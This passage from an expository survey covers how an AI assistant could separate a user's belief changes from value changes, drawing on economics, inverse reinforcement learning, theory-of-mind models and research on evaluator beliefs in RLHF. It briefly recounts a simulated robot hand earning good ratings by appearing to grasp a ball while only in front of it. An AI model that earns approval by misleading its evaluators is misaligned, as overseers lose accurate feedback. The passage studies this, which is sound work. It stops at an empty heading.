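Asking the person whether a change was legitimate doesn't settle the matter. Requiring their approval beforehand excludes some changes that seem fine. The racist who befriended a new neighbour, for example, might have rejected the idea in advance. If approval can come afterwards, Elsa's change counts as legitimate.

Kanwal and Tran leave the influence budget, the baseline and the measure of distance open, and acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgements. Developers would probably choose first, and some of them earn more when users come to rely on their products. Public institutions could also choose. As Kanwal and Tran point out, schools already teach tolerance and health agencies already try to reduce the desire to smoke. But citizens can read a school curriculum and argue about it, while a private assistant's effects on millions of separate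 users are much harder to see. Disagreement about who should decide does not make the idea useless, just as people who disagree about the exact limits of a fair trial can still recognise a rigged one.

We can sometimes judge whether a change was legitimate without knowing whether it was in beliefs or values. Drugging people to make them love jazz is wrong whichever it alters, and a developer can forbid an assistant to lie without first working out which its lies would affect. How a change comes about is therefore the right place to start for rules about an assistant's own conduct.

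Limits on outcomes are different because they depend on telling values apart from beliefs. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' educational preferences can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences. A tutoring system that corrected them would be reducing factual error, as epistemic integrity encourages. But if the system recorded the result as a shift in underlying preferences, the correction would count against its influence budget. When the system cannot observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people would act in a fixed decision context, which in their model includes people's beliefs. Holding beliefs fixed requires the same distinction between beliefs and values that this view was meant to set aside, so the sceptics' problem applies here too.

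### Why an assistant still needs the distinction

Many changes in feedback have nothing to do with the assistant, and knowing that such a change was legitimate is not enough to decide how to respond to it. A user who gave up beef after reading sound evidence may go back to it if a later study contradicts that evidence. A user who gave it up after long reflection on the lives of cattle probably will not, and may want to avoid leather too.

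The distinction also matters for repairing a change that should not have happened. An accurate forecast will help a fan the assistant misled about the rain, but not a fan it made feel guilty about leaving the house.

Elsa's case is harder still. If the cult also taught her that jazz cures illness, an assistant could correct that belief and see how much of her enthusiasm remains. But she may still love the music after leaving the cult and understanding what it did to her. Refusing to play it for her would take away something she now enjoys without undoing the coercion.

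## Which observations can separate learning from a change of values

The impossibility results concern an observer who watches people choose in unchanging circumstances and assumes almost nothing about them. Economists who study education, hiring or sport usually have more evidence. They can tell people something new, ask what they believe, record outcomes, follow people over time, or observe them in different circumstances. Each method can separate learning from a change of values if some further assumption holds.

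### Giving people new information

Take the user whose share of beef dinners fell from 65% to 45%, either because their estimate of the risk, p, rose from 0.2 to 0.6 or because their concern for health, w, rose from 2 to 6. Suppose a large new study now puts the risk at 0.1 and the user believes it. Beef then scores 2 − 0.1 × w. If their beliefs had changed, w is still 2, so beef scores 1.8 and they choose it over lentils 69% of the time. If their values had changed, w is 6, so beef scores 1.4 and they choose it 60% of the time.

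The news helps because it fixes one of the two unknowns. From a rate of 60%, the assistant can work out that w is 6, and since w × p was 1.2 before the news, p must have been 0.2. This assumes that w stayed the same in the weeks around the news, which is much safer than assuming it did so for years.

Some news is more useful than other news:

| Risk according to the news | Beef chosen if beliefs had changed | Beef chosen if values had changed |
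|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 7% |

News that beef is perfectly safe would not help tell the explanations apart, because concern for health would no longer affect the choice. With a reported risk of 0.1, the assistant would need to observe about 300 dinners to distinguish them with a 5% chance of error either way, and with a risk of 0.2 it would need about 70. Alarming news would be the most informative, but an honest assistant has to report the risk the evidence supports.

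The test fails if people only half believe the news. A user whose beliefs had changed, and whose belief moved from 0.6 to 0.3 after reading the study, would choose beef 60% of the time, just as often as a user whose values had changed and who fully accepted the study. This is a realistic worry because experiments commonly find that people respond too little to strong evidence. News can also change people's values, for example by describing heart disease vividly.

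In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2011) report a real experiment of this kind with undergraduates at New York University. They asked the students to estimate their future earnings with each major, their ability in it, and the probability that they would graduate in it. They then gave the students accurate figures on what graduates earn and repeated the questions. Students rarely choose a major more than once, but the researchers could compare the probabilities students gave before and after seeing the figures.

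In a simplified version of their model, the appeal of a major to a student is

appeal = taste for the major + value of perceived ability + value of the life expected after graduation.

If a student's tastes stay the same during the session, subtracting the earlier appeal from the later one cancels them out. The remaining change comes from the new beliefs, and its size shows how much the student cares about earnings. Some students had overestimated graduates' earnings and others had underestimated them, so the same figures should have raised some expectations and lowered others. A general change of mood could hardly explain both.

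Comparing different students would work less well, because students who like a subject also tend to expect higher earnings from it. A simple comparison therefore attributes choices to earnings when they partly reflect taste. Wiswall and Zafar found that taste mattered most and that such comparisons greatly exaggerate the influence of earnings. From their experiment, they estimated that a 10% rise in expected earnings in one period of life raises the probability of choosing a major by only 0.3% to 0.7% of its previous level, so a 30% chance would become 30.1% or 30.2%.

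But "taste" in this model covers everything the measured beliefs don't explain. It includes the cost of switching majors, which is probably why taste played a much larger part for third-year students than for those in their first two years. It would also include any belief the researchers didn't ask about, such as how helpful the lecturers are. An assistant that attributed every unexplained change to values would also mistake such costs and beliefs for values, on a larger scale.

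### Asking people what they believe

Most earlier research on college majors inferred students' expectations from what graduates earned. Wiswall and Zafar cite the economist Charles Manski's 1993 warning that the same choices may fit several combinations of expectations and preferences. In a 2004 survey of the field, Manski argued for measuring expectations directly by asking people for probabilities.

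In the dinner example, a single answer about the risk from beef could show whether the user has learned something or changed values. If the user puts the risk at 60%, w must be 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, and if the user puts it at 20%, w must be 6. The answer has to be fairly exact, though, especially when the risk is small. If the user says 10% but acts on 20%, the assistant will conclude that w is 12 instead of 6. Many people also say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

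More seriously, people may adjust their stated beliefs to justify their choices. A user who now cares more about health may defend choosing lentils by saying that beef is dangerous. Paying people for accurate answers does not always prevent this, as the case of the woman with the paralysed husband showed. One safeguard is to check whether stated beliefs respond to evidence. Wiswall and Zafar's students revised their expectations sensibly when they saw the true figures, and their stated plans followed their expectations. People who were only justifying their choices would have had little reason to respond this way.

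The question also has to be about the belief that the choice depends on. Wiswall and Zafar asked students separately about graduates in general and about their own prospects, because a student can accept that historians earn little and expect to be an exception. Similarly, a user with a family history of heart disease might accept 0.1 as the average risk but choose dinners based on their own risk, which they put at 0.3.

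Researchers can also ask people about their values. In *The Role of Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Discount Rates, and Earnings Expectations*, Patnaik, Venator and colleagues combine students' beliefs about future earnings with survey measures of their patience and attitude to risk. A student may avoid a major because they think its earnings are uncertain or because they dislike even a little uncertainty, and the extra questions help to tell these apart. Measuring both beliefs and values also provides a check. If a user's stated belief and stated concern for health together imply that they would eat beef 65% of the time, but they eat it 45% of the time, at least one of the answers is wrong or something else has changed.

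### Comparing beliefs with what happens

Knowing what someone believes does not show whether the belief is accurate. Duraj shows what records of outcomes can add, using the example of an employer at a job fair who hires applicants from one group more often than from another. Each person hired later performs a task, which succeeds or fails. A success is worth g to the employer, a failure is worth b (a negative number), and not hiring is worth 0. An employer who gives an applicant a chance q of succeeding therefore values hiring at

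q × g + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose the employer follows the logistic rule and hires 73% of applicants from group A but 50% from group B. The table gives two explanations for the difference. Its last column shows how the employer would respond to a subsidy of 3 for each hire who succeeds.

| | q | g | b | Value of hiring | Hired | Hired with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1/2 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 73% | 92% |
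| Group B, if the employer underrates them | 1/3 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Group B, if the employer dislikes hiring them | 1/2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 50% | 82% |

Hiring rates alone are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two. They are also consistent with a more innocent explanation, that the employer correctly believes applicants from group B succeed less often. Records of job performance can rule out this last explanation. In Duraj's example, half of each group would succeed, so an employer who acts as if applicants from group B had a 1/3 chance of success is mistaken.

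But performance records do not show what chance of success the employer assumes when hiring. Duraj infers this from choices across varied menus, of which the subsidy is a simple case. The subsidy adds q × 3 to the value of hiring, so an employer who expects a third of group B to succeed responds less than one who expects half of them to. Together, the two kinds of data show what the employer believes and whether it is true. If the employer underrates group B, one remedy is to show them the performance records, which should raise the hiring rate. The records should not change the choices of an employer who dislikes the group, because that employer already knows how well its members perform.

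This method assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, so it cannot help with the football fan, for whom the value of a stadium seat depends on the rain. Duraj also assumes that the outcome can be observed after every choice, but in practice nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. An employer who demands more of group B may hire only its strongest members, who may then outperform the hires from group A even though the groups are equally able.

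How well an assistant can separate learning from a change of values depends largely on how soon outcomes arrive. It can check a user's beliefs about rain or traffic against the facts within a day. But the effect of eating beef on one person's health may take decades to appear, and even then nobody can tell how eating lentils instead would have affected that person.

### Changes the person could have predicted

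Records of the same people over time offer further evidence. In the general model of Frick and colleagues, a person's utilities can change from one period to the next in any way, as long as the person's own choices do not cause the change. The person knows their current utilities and picks the best option. An observer who sees only the choices can say that

P(x is chosen now, given earlier choices) = P(x has the highest utility now, given earlier choices).

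Earlier choices help predict later ones because utilities tend to persist. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 was more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democratic in 2016, even if voting in 2016 changed nobody's mind.

Even this permissive model rules out some behaviour. Suppose 80% of shoppers in one shop choose brand x and 20% choose brand y. A second shop with similar customers also sells brand z, which takes a few buyers from y and none from x. The buyers of x in the two shops are then the same kind of people, so the model implies that they will make the same choices next time. If merely seeing z changed what they bought later, the model would be wrong.

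Learning a fixed but unknown taste is a special case of this model. A single round of choices cannot distinguish it from changing tastes, but choices over time can, because a learner's estimates do not drift in a direction that the learner could have predicted. If u is again an option's true utility and u(t) the person's estimate of it, what they now expect their next estimate to be is

E[u(t+1) | what they know now] = E[u | what they know now] = u(t).

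The first step holds because averaging tomorrow's possible estimates over everything one might learn gives today's estimate. For example, the person who has been to one quartet concert has an estimate of 1, with a variance of 0.5. If their enjoyment of a second concert is y, their new estimate will be (2 × 1 + y) / 3. They expect y to be 1, so they expect their estimate to stay at 1.

Values, unlike beliefs about a fixed taste, can change in a predictable direction. A couple expecting a baby may predict with some confidence that they will care less about nightlife next year. In *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, Pramanik (2026) likewise uses the absence of predictable drift to distinguish new beliefs about a fixed taste from changes in preferences.

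Frick and colleagues turn this into a test of what people will commit to. Suppose people can book two evenings now, one for this month and one for next year. Someone who is learning a fixed taste, and now prefers quartets to the cinema, expects to prefer them next year too. They would never book a quartet for this month and the cinema for next year if they could book the same thing twice. The expectant couple might well book a nightclub for this month and a quiet restaurant for next year. Under fairly mild conditions, this test separates people who are learning a fixed taste from all others who plan ahead rationally. But it assumes that one evening doesn't affect how much people enjoy the next. People who like variety violate that assumption, and they also book different things.

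A weaker test needs no bookings. If people choose quartets over the cinema and are learning a fixed taste, at least some of them must make the same choice when the same two options come up again. If all of them switched, they could have predicted the switch. This test works only for a choice between two options. With more options, everyone who chose one can abandon it without their tastes having changed. For example, diners who don't yet know whether they like mild or hot curry may order medium to be safe, find out which they prefer, and never order medium again.

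Duraj describes a related sign that learning has finished. A student who is unsure which career would suit her has reason to prefer a flexible summer job to a specialised internship. Once she knows her taste, she loses this reason to keep her options open. Similarly, a user who moves from single concert tickets to a season ticket has probably finished learning whether they like concerts. If they lose interest two years later, learning about their own taste is a less likely explanation, although the orchestra may have got worse.

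### Why the drift test needs correct priors

The proof that learning produces no predictable drift uses an average over what the person thinks might happen. This matches the average an observer would see only if the person's initial expectations, or priors, are accurate. Suppose newcomers to chamber music start with an average estimate of 0, but their true average enjoyment is 1. With the same variances as before, their average estimate rises to 0.5 after one concert, 0.67 after two and 0.75 after three. An assistant with records of earlier users could predict this rise, even though nobody's values have changed.

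It therefore matters who made the prediction. If only the assistant foresaw the change, the user may have started with a mistaken prior. If the user foresaw it too, learning about a fixed taste is a poor explanation, because a learner would already have taken the expected news into account. Wiswall and Zafar make this point about students, who should lower their expectations now if they expect to find out later that they were too optimistic. An assistant could ask its users every few months how they expect their preferences to change.

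The test also has to use the strength of people's preferences, not just their choices. Suppose newcomers' prior estimate of a quartet concert's value is 0, which is correct on average, and they can always go to the cinema, which is worth 0.5. None of them would choose a quartet. If they all receive a free ticket to one concert, 24% will enjoy it enough to raise their estimate above 0.5 and will choose a quartet next time. The share choosing quartets predictably rises from 0 to 24%, although the average estimate is still 0.

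Passing the test does not prove that someone is learning, since values that wander up and down at random show no predictable drift either.

Past experience also makes the two hard to separate, because habits change what people like, while experiments with new options change what they believe. Frick and colleagues' main model excludes both. A lottery can show whether an experience had an effect. Suppose that many users ask an assistant to surprise them with either jazz or a quartet, and a lottery decides which they get. Since they all made the same request, if the groups' later choices differ by more than chance would explain, the music they heard must be the cause. The lottery doesn't show whether the music gave them a new habit or new information. Pramanik studies a more complicated case, in which people's preferences change in response to what others infer about those preferences, as when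 investors respond to the market mood that trading reveals. The resulting behaviour can violate every model in which preferences evolve independently of such inferences.

### How much beliefs should move

An assistant that relies on what users say they believe needs a way to tell whether these statements behave like beliefs. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) propose a test that compares how far beliefs move with how much more certain people become. The test does not require knowing what evidence people have seen.

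If someone gives an event a probability of π, their uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in π. For people who start with correct priors and follow Bayes' rule, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. To see why, let π′ be the next belief. Learners cannot predict the direction of change, so the average of π′ is π. The average squared change, (π′ − π)², and the average fall in uncertainty, π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′), therefore both equal the average of π′² minus π².

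Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that beef is harmful, and that a new study is equally likely to move them to 80% or 20%. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09 either way, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

A user's answers over five months might be 30%, 70%, 30%, 70% and 30%. The movement is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, but the user ends no more certain than at the start. A rational learner who begins at 30% should average at most 0.21 of total movement, which is the learner's initial uncertainty. One such record is weak evidence, because a rational learner could in principle show movement of 0.64 or more up to a third of the time. If many users' answers swung like this, the swings would probably reflect mood, careless answering or the latest headline.

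Too little movement is also suspicious. Someone who goes from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and then 95% has a movement of only 0.04, while their uncertainty falls by 0.20. If this pattern is common, people are changing their minds in small steps whose direction they could have predicted. They may be taking in old evidence too slowly, or gradually talking themselves into a belief that suits a new value.

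The test is about beliefs and cannot show that values have changed, but similar arithmetic applies to a person who is learning their own taste. In the concert example, the variance of the estimate falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 over the first three concerts, so the squared movement should average 0.5, then 0.17, then 0.08. After the third concert, the total squared movement from then on should average no more than 0.25. If users' liking for quartets still moves by 0.5 a month after several years, they are not just learning a fixed taste. Either their taste is changing or their ratings are very noisy. Asking for the same rating again an hour later would help to separate these, since a taste is unlikely to change so fast.

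### Observing people in different circumstances

The user who exercised on 73% of tired evenings might have enjoyed exercise or wanted its benefits. Let e be how much more they enjoy exercising than staying in, and f how much they value feeling fit the next day. Exercise raises the chance of feeling fit from 25% to 75%, so the observed rate gives one equation:

e + 0.5 × f = 1.

If the medicine that cancels this benefit lowers the rate to 27%, the second equation is e = −1, so f must be 4. In that case, the user exercises only for the benefits.

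Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose a person follows the logistic rule and has the same rewards in two environments. If the transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough between the two, the person's behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

The two environments have to differ in how much exercise raises the chance of feeling fit. A medicine that lowered that chance to 55% with exercise and 5% without it would make the user feel worse, but exercise would still add 50 percentage points, so the second equation would be the same as the first. A small difference helps little in practice. If exercise added 45 points instead of 50, the user's rate would fall from 73% to 69%. An assistant that measured it as 71% by mistake would estimate f at about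 2 instead of 4.

The theorem also allows for the possibility that no single set of rewards fits the behaviour in both environments, which can be a useful warning. Suppose the user switches to another medicine, with which exercise adds 25 points. The estimates above predict that they will exercise on 50% of evenings. If they exercise on 80%, either their values have changed or their beliefs about the medicine differ from the assistant's.

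The method depends on knowing what the user believes about exercise. If nobody told the user that the first medicine cancels the benefits of exercise, they would keep exercising on 73% of evenings, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that they enjoy it. The assistant would make the same mistake if it assumed rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Asking the user what they expect from exercise would be safer.

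Estimates of patience also depend on an assumption about noise. When researchers apply the logistic rule to choices with later consequences, it adds a random bonus to every action, including putting off a decision. Frick and colleagues show that this leads to odd predictions. For example, a student with offers from two PhD programmes can decide before or after the visit days without penalty, and a visit can only help, but the most widely used version of the model predicts that the student will usually decide before the visits. In a simple choice between consuming now and waiting, it also exaggerates patience in people who usually wait and impatience in those who usually don't. An assistant using such a model could therefore mistake a small change in someone's patience for a large one.

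Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, a few well-chosen experiments are enough to learn everything about the rewards that behaviour can reveal. If only certain environments are available, always picking the most informative one next is close to the best possible strategy. Amin and Singh assume that people always choose the best option, so their method cannot recover the scale of the rewards. If people instead follow the logistic rule, the observer can recover the scale from how often they choose a worse option.

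One of their examples is a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants. An assistant should not rearrange a user's life, but it can learn from changes that happen anyway, such as a new medicine, a price rise or a move to another city. But large changes may also affect what the user values, which would break the assumption that rewards stayed the same.

A developer might try to solve this by comparing different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which observing two or three experts is enough, including a case in which they differ only in how much they discount the future. This makes sense for experts who share a goal, such as drivers trying to reach the same address. But two users of an assistant may want quite different things, and a developer who assumed they had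 the same values would misjudge what each of them values.

### When the goal is known

In some activities, an observer can assume what people value and infer what they believe. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studied where professional players direct their serves, either to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Game theory predicts that players mix these directions so that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning the game, but the data did not fit this prediction. The researchers then calculated each player's best serving strategy against the receiver, and found that most elite servers would have won significantly more often by using it.

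Rawat and Rust explain how such data can reveal beliefs. They assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If the server keeps choosing a direction that wins less often, they attribute this to a mistaken belief about how the choice affects the chance of winning. They also have to restrict the form these beliefs can take, because too many different beliefs would fit the serve directions alone.

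The assumption that players care only about winning leaves out smaller concerns. A player with a sore shoulder may avoid serves that hurt, and in the model this would look like a belief that those serves are less effective. If the shoulder got worse during the season, the player's beliefs about tactics would appear to change.

An assistant can use the same approach when a user has an obvious goal. Someone who asks for the quickest route to work and then ignores it probably believes that another route is faster. They may also like the view on the other route, which the assistant can find out by asking.

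### What an assistant could try with a user's consent

The easiest of these methods to use in everyday conversation combines new information with questions about beliefs. The assistant asks the user who has gone off beef how likely they think beef is to harm them. It then offers the best evidence, which puts the risk at 20%, asks again a little later, and tracks what the user chooses.

| Stated risk before | Stated risk after | Beef chosen afterwards | Most likely explanation |
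|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 65% | The user had a false belief and has corrected it |
| 20% | 20% | 45% | The user cares more about health than before |
| 60% | 60% | 45% | The user does not trust the evidence |
| 60% | 20% | 45% | The first answer was an excuse, or the second was only polite |

The last case shows why we need both the answers and the dinners. If someone's belief really fell from 60% to 20% and they still avoid beef, their concern about health must have tripled just as they read the evidence. More likely, one of their answers did not reflect what they believed.

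Even this test would need more than two months of nightly dinners to give a reliable result, and the user might change again in the meantime. Asking how strongly they prefer one dish to the other would be quicker, but it relies more on how well they know their own preferences. The assistant could also ask what they would choose if the risk were 60%. As long as the user can predict their own choices, this question offers some of the benefit of the most revealing news without deceiving anyone.

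Users could also agree to say every few months how they expect their tastes to change, or to have one of two kinds of music chosen for them at random. Both require little effort and do little harm. Randomly delaying information would give developers a cleaner comparison between users who have it and users who do not. That might be acceptable for film reviews, but not for evidence about a health risk. Comparing beliefs with outcomes is practical for weather and journey times, where developers can soon check a user's forecasts.

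These methods work least well for the most important changes. A user who has become more religious or lost interest in a career may not be able to name a probability that the assistant could check or a piece of news that would settle the question. The assistant can still ask what would change their mind and, if they name a fact, help them find out whether it is true.

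## Whether a system can model what its evaluators believe

If an assistant knew how risky a user thinks beef is, it could work out how much the user cares about health. It could ask, but few people want to answer a question about probabilities with every rating. People who evaluate an AI system's work also rely on many beliefs at once, including beliefs about what the system has just done. Some researchers have therefore tried to give systems a model of what people believe, so that the systems can attribute whatever those beliefs don't explain to people's values.

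### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The idea comes from research on how people infer what others think and want. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe a hungry student on a campus where three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he was hoping for Mexican food, although neither spot has a Mexican truck.

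A program can reach the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. In the method used by *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), each possible explanation starts with a weight, and the program multiplies this weight by the probability of each action under that explanation. Suppose that each truck is equally likely to be the student's favourite, and that the actions have these probabilities:

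| Favourite truck | Walks past the Korean truck | Turns back at the Lebanese truck | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 7% |
| Lebanese | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Mexican | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 88% |

The full models also infer what the student believed about the hidden spot. As with beef and health, the same choice fits different combinations of belief and desire. He may have been confident of finding the Mexican truck and mildly keen on it, or doubtful and very keen. The models can still produce an estimate because they include prior probabilities for each belief and desire, and information about what the student can see from each place.

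Baker and colleagues compared their model with the judgements of 16 people who watched animated scenes like this one. The correlation was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. A simpler model, in which the student always knew where the trucks were, reached only 0.67 for desires, so leaving out beliefs made the inferences about desires worse. In a larger study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs across 73 scenes. But a rule that used only the direction of movement matched people's judgements about beliefs almost as well (0.77). All these figures measure agreement with human observers rather than accuracy, since the student was an animated shape with no real beliefs.

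These models let beliefs change at every step but keep desires constant throughout a scene. When the student turns round, the only explanation they allow is that what he has just seen changed his beliefs. But he would behave exactly the same way if he had stopped wanting Mexican food on the way. Assuming constant desires is safe over a lunch break, but not over several years of feedback.

### People who are mistaken or inconsistent

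*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also models people who give in to temptation. In the model, a reward d days away counts for only 1 / (1 + d) of its full value. Someone who can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110. A month later they change their mind and take the $100, although their beliefs about the payments and the value they place on money have stayed the same. An assistant that compared the plan with the later choice could easily mistake this reversal for a change of values.

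In one example from Evans and colleagues, a woman takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have taken the long way to avoid a tempting doughnut shop, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If she did know, her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles. The model assigns a probability to each of these possibilities. When 40 people explained the route in their own words, their most common explanations were largely the ones the model ranked highest. In another test, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants thought so too, close to an even split.

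People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring such mistakes:

1. The system watches a person attempt tasks whose goals it already knows.
2. It looks for a set of false beliefs under which the person's actions would have been nearly the best available.
3. It uses these beliefs to work out what the person wants in new tasks.

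Twelve people tried the method with Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. They crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The system worked out where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to take them there. The rate of successful landings then increased significantly. Players' average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

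The method relies on knowing the person's goals in the first step. In simulations, an alternative that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than guessing but much worse than this method. Even with known goals, the system needs data from several different tasks, because any behaviour in a single task could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, which they consider reasonable for someone who has had some practice but still finds the controls confusing. The assumption would fail for a player who was learning quickly.

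### A model of what evaluators think they saw

When people evaluate an AI system, they may also be wrong about what it did. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it a good rating when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the system knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, the good rating is accurate evidence that the evaluator wants the hand to grasp the ball.

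Their human belief model has four parts:

- a list of features that evaluators care about, such as whether the hand grasps the ball;
- a function λ that gives the true strength of each feature in everything the system might do;
- a function ε that gives the strength the evaluator believes each feature has, based on what they observe;
- any limits on what the evaluator's values could be.

The values are a set of weights R, one for each feature. The real worth of a behaviour and the rating it receives are then

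worth = the sum over all features of λ × R

rating = the sum over all features of ε × R.

The system knows λ, ε and the ratings, and has to find R.

In the paper's simplest example, a child called Alice rates four stories. She cares about four features and, in this case, perceives them correctly.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
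| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Story 2 shows that the weights for a non-linear plot and moral lessons add up to 1. Subtracting twice this from the equation for story 4 leaves a weight of 4 − 2 = 2 for a non-linear plot, so moral lessons have a weight of −1. Story 3 then gives scariness a weight of 1, and story 1 gives rule-breaking −2. The system can now predict how much Alice would like any story. For example, a story with only a moral lesson has the same features as three times story 2 minus story 4, so she would rate it 3 × 1 − 4 = −1.

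In general, feedback determines the worth of everything the system might do if the true features of each possible behaviour equal some weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed they saw. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it meets this condition. The condition is also necessary if nothing is known in advance about the evaluator's values. Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. For example, if we already knew that the weights for scariness and moral lessons were opposites, Alice would not have to rate story 3.

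The evaluator's beliefs don't have to be true. Suppose a reviewer gives valid code a weight of 2 and security flaws a weight of −5. They miss the flaw in one valid program and rate it 2. A system that models them as having seen the flaw would infer that they don't mind flaws, but if it models them as having missed it, the rating gives no information about how much they mind. If they then spot a flaw in another valid program and rate it −3, the system can infer the weight of −5 and work out that the first program also deserved −3. But if reviewers never notice any flaw, no amount of their feedback will reveal how much they dislike flaws.

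### When nobody knows the exact model

Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, let alone an exact record of how the person perceives them. Lang and Forré therefore ask when an approximate model is good enough. In their terms, one model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the other allows. They prove that a system can infer the right values from a model that is complete and covers the true one. But a model that covers more possibilities may leave more of them unresolved, so a designer cannot simply include every feature they can think of.

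They suggest building a covering model from a large AI model, whose internal activity may already represent the features people care about. Training would work roughly like this:

1. One version of the model, which simulates the evaluator's understanding, processes what the evaluator saw.
2. The system finds weights on this version's internal activity that predict the evaluator's ratings.
3. It applies the same weights to the internal activity of a more capable version that processes the full behaviour.

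The simulated evaluator is the most speculative part. If evaluators make mistakes only because they lack information, the capable version could play this role by processing only what they saw. If evaluators also misunderstand what they see, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier version from its training, which they hope has similar blind spots. They point out that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show whether any of this works.

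The theory also assumes exact ratings. If Alice rated story 2 at 2 instead of 1, perhaps because she was in a good mood, the same calculation would give weights of −5 for rule-breaking, 0 for a non-linear plot, −2 for scariness and 2 for moral lessons. That one extra point would reverse her inferred tastes, from liking scary stories and disliking moral lessons to the opposite, so in practice the system would need many more than four ratings.

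The designer's choice of features matters just as much, because it partly determines where the line between beliefs and values falls. Lang and Forré note that a model with only one feature, "goodness", can always reproduce the evaluator's values and ratings. In this model, Alice's weight for goodness never changes, and every new rating reflects a new belief about how good a story is. They set the model aside because anyone who could specify it would already know her values.

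### What raters believe about the AI's abilities

Raters also have beliefs about what a system will be able to do after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, and someone who expects mistakes should prefer the inland one, even if both care equally about speed and safety.

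To test whether such beliefs affect real preferences, they recruited 259 people online and divided them at random into three groups. One group watched a video in which a simulated self-driving car obeyed the traffic laws and overtook a slower car. Another saw the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

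Attention checks left 146 participants, and the researchers removed eight at random to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a random person from the crash group would have more cautious preferences than a random person from the good-driving group about two times in three, ignoring ties. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

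This is fairly good evidence that a short video can change people's feedback, although the researchers excluded over 40% of participants and analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. It is weaker evidence that the video worked by changing beliefs. People who had seen the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's driving, so their opinion of the car had probably fallen. But watching a crash may also make safety feel more important. Dietrich and List would call this a change in what is motivationally salient, and it would affect the choices in the same way.

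In simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, accurate beliefs about an agent's abilities did not always produce the best training results. The raters judged an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, it did better with raters who expected this than with raters who expected perfect play. When only a tenth of its moves were random, it did better with raters who expected perfect play.

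### How a wrong belief model creates false value change

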